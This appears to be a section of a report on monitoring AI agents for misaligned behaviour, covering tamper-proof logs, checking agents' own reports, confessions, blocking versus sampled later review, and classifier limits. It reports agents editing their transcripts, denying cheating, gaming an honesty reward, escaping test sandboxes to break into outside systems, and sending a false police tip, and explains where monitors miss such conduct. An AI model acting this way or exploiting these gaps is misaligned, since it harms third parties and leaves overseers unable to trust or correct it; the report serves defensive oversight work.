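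Records of an agent's actions can be unreliable. The agents in the Hugging Face incident looked for ways to edit their own transcripts, and METR found successful small-scale alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Operators therefore need a log of actions recorded by software that the agent can't change.

### The final report and later confessions

Once a task is complete, the monitor can compare the agent's own account of its work with the record. In the billing example, the claim about the leap-year calculation conflicts with the code. The monitor doesn't have to detect a lie from the wording, and the comparison works equally well if the model made an honest mistake.

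The monitor can also ask the agent whether it broke any rules. When AISI did this, models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Models often reported the action but said it was allowed, and they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. These answers are still useful, because a reviewer who learns that the agent searched the internet for a solution can judge independently whether that was allowed.

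AISI's result concerns models that simply answered a question. A developer can also train a model to report on its own conduct, as Anthropic did for its self-assessments. A denial from such a model would still be weaker evidence than an admission, because a model that misbehaved has more reason to deny it.

Rewarding honesty can also backfire. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after signs that the model was exploiting its rewards. Among other things, it had been filling its answers with disclaimers and caveats to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. If a model confesses to a possible shortcut in every report, its confessions can't be used to identify the runs in which it took one. A developer testing confessions therefore has to measure how often the model falsely confesses in honest runs as well as how often it confesses in dishonest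 ones, and check that each confession names a particular action.

### Blocking an action and reviewing it later

Agents act through tool calls, which are requests for other software to take actions such as running a command or submitting a form. A monitor can prevent harm if it checks each request before the software acts on it, but if it only reads the transcript afterwards, it can only discover harm that has already happened.

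Until summer 2026, Anthropic relied heavily on later review. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review of old transcripts, which found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

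Reviewing a sample of transcripts catches common faults more reliably than rare ones. If the operator reviews 5% of transcripts and the reviewer never makes a mistake, a fault that occurs in 50 runs has a 92% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.95^50), while a break-in that occurs in only one run has a 5% chance.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's description gives neither its recall nor its false-positive rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it would catch. It also covers only those behaviours, so it would probably have allowed the police tip, which came from a test with permitted internet access and involved no escape.

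Later reviews can look for many more kinds of misconduct, but only in the records they cover. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes automatic review of employees' use of Claude Code and checks on proposed changes to shared code. A commentary by ai.rud.is (2026) on the company's August risk report points out that the reviews still missed some employees and some use on sensitive computing clusters. By the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended the reviews to most other internal use of agents.

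Reviews can also come very late. Philadelphia's police department dated the false tip to 18 July and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reported this criticism. The tip was marked as spam, so nobody investigated an innocent person because of it. Sometimes outsiders find the problem first. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions independent researchers who discovered that OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May.

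Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This limits what the evaluations can measure, but it prevents the harm without relying on a monitor to detect it.

A later review can compare incidents, which a blocking check can't. When Anthropic studied its cybersecurity cases together, it found two recurring problems. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic suspects that flaws in training tasks contributed, and fixing them could prevent misconduct that no monitor would have caught.

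Monitoring only works if people act on the flags. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, and so left those tasks in use longer than they should have.

### Which findings about misuse carry over

Repeated checks cause false alarms for agents as they do for responses. A long task may involve hundreds of checks, so the operator should again calibrate the threshold on whole runs. Monitors probably also miss more in long agent transcripts, as they do in other long texts, because the evidence may be a single line, such as a hard-coded date, in 30,000 words.

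The accuracy figures don't carry over to misaligned behaviour because researchers measured them mostly on harmful answers to harmful requests. In those cases, classifiers such as SentGuard can flag an answer almost immediately by combining the dangerous question with a willing opening. In the billing example, the willing opening, "I'll fix that now", is what the user hopes to read, so it doesn't suggest harm. An F1 of 84 on the standard benchmarks is no evidence that a classifier would recognise the false fix, which it may not even treat as harmful.

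Cascades can still save money, but they need a different first stage. A topic filter can send all biology questions to a larger classifier because dangerous biology is a recognisable subject. Cheating can occur in any coding task, so a filter for code would send nearly everything to the larger classifier. A check on permissions or changed files takes little compute and would send fewer cases, though it would miss misconduct that stays within the agent's permissions, such as the special case for one date.

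Confirmed misalignment also calls for a different response from confirmed misuse. An operator can close the account of a user who builds ransomware, but a customer whose agent cheats has done nothing wrong. Every other customer's agent may have the same tendency because it runs on the same model, so it makes sense to group flags by model version and type of task, whereas a misuse team would group them by account.

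A human attacker learns from each visible block and rewords the request. An agent in ordinary use learns little from a block because it usually starts its next task with no memory of the last one. During training, however, an agent can learn from blocks, and Anthropic modified the classifier used there so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.
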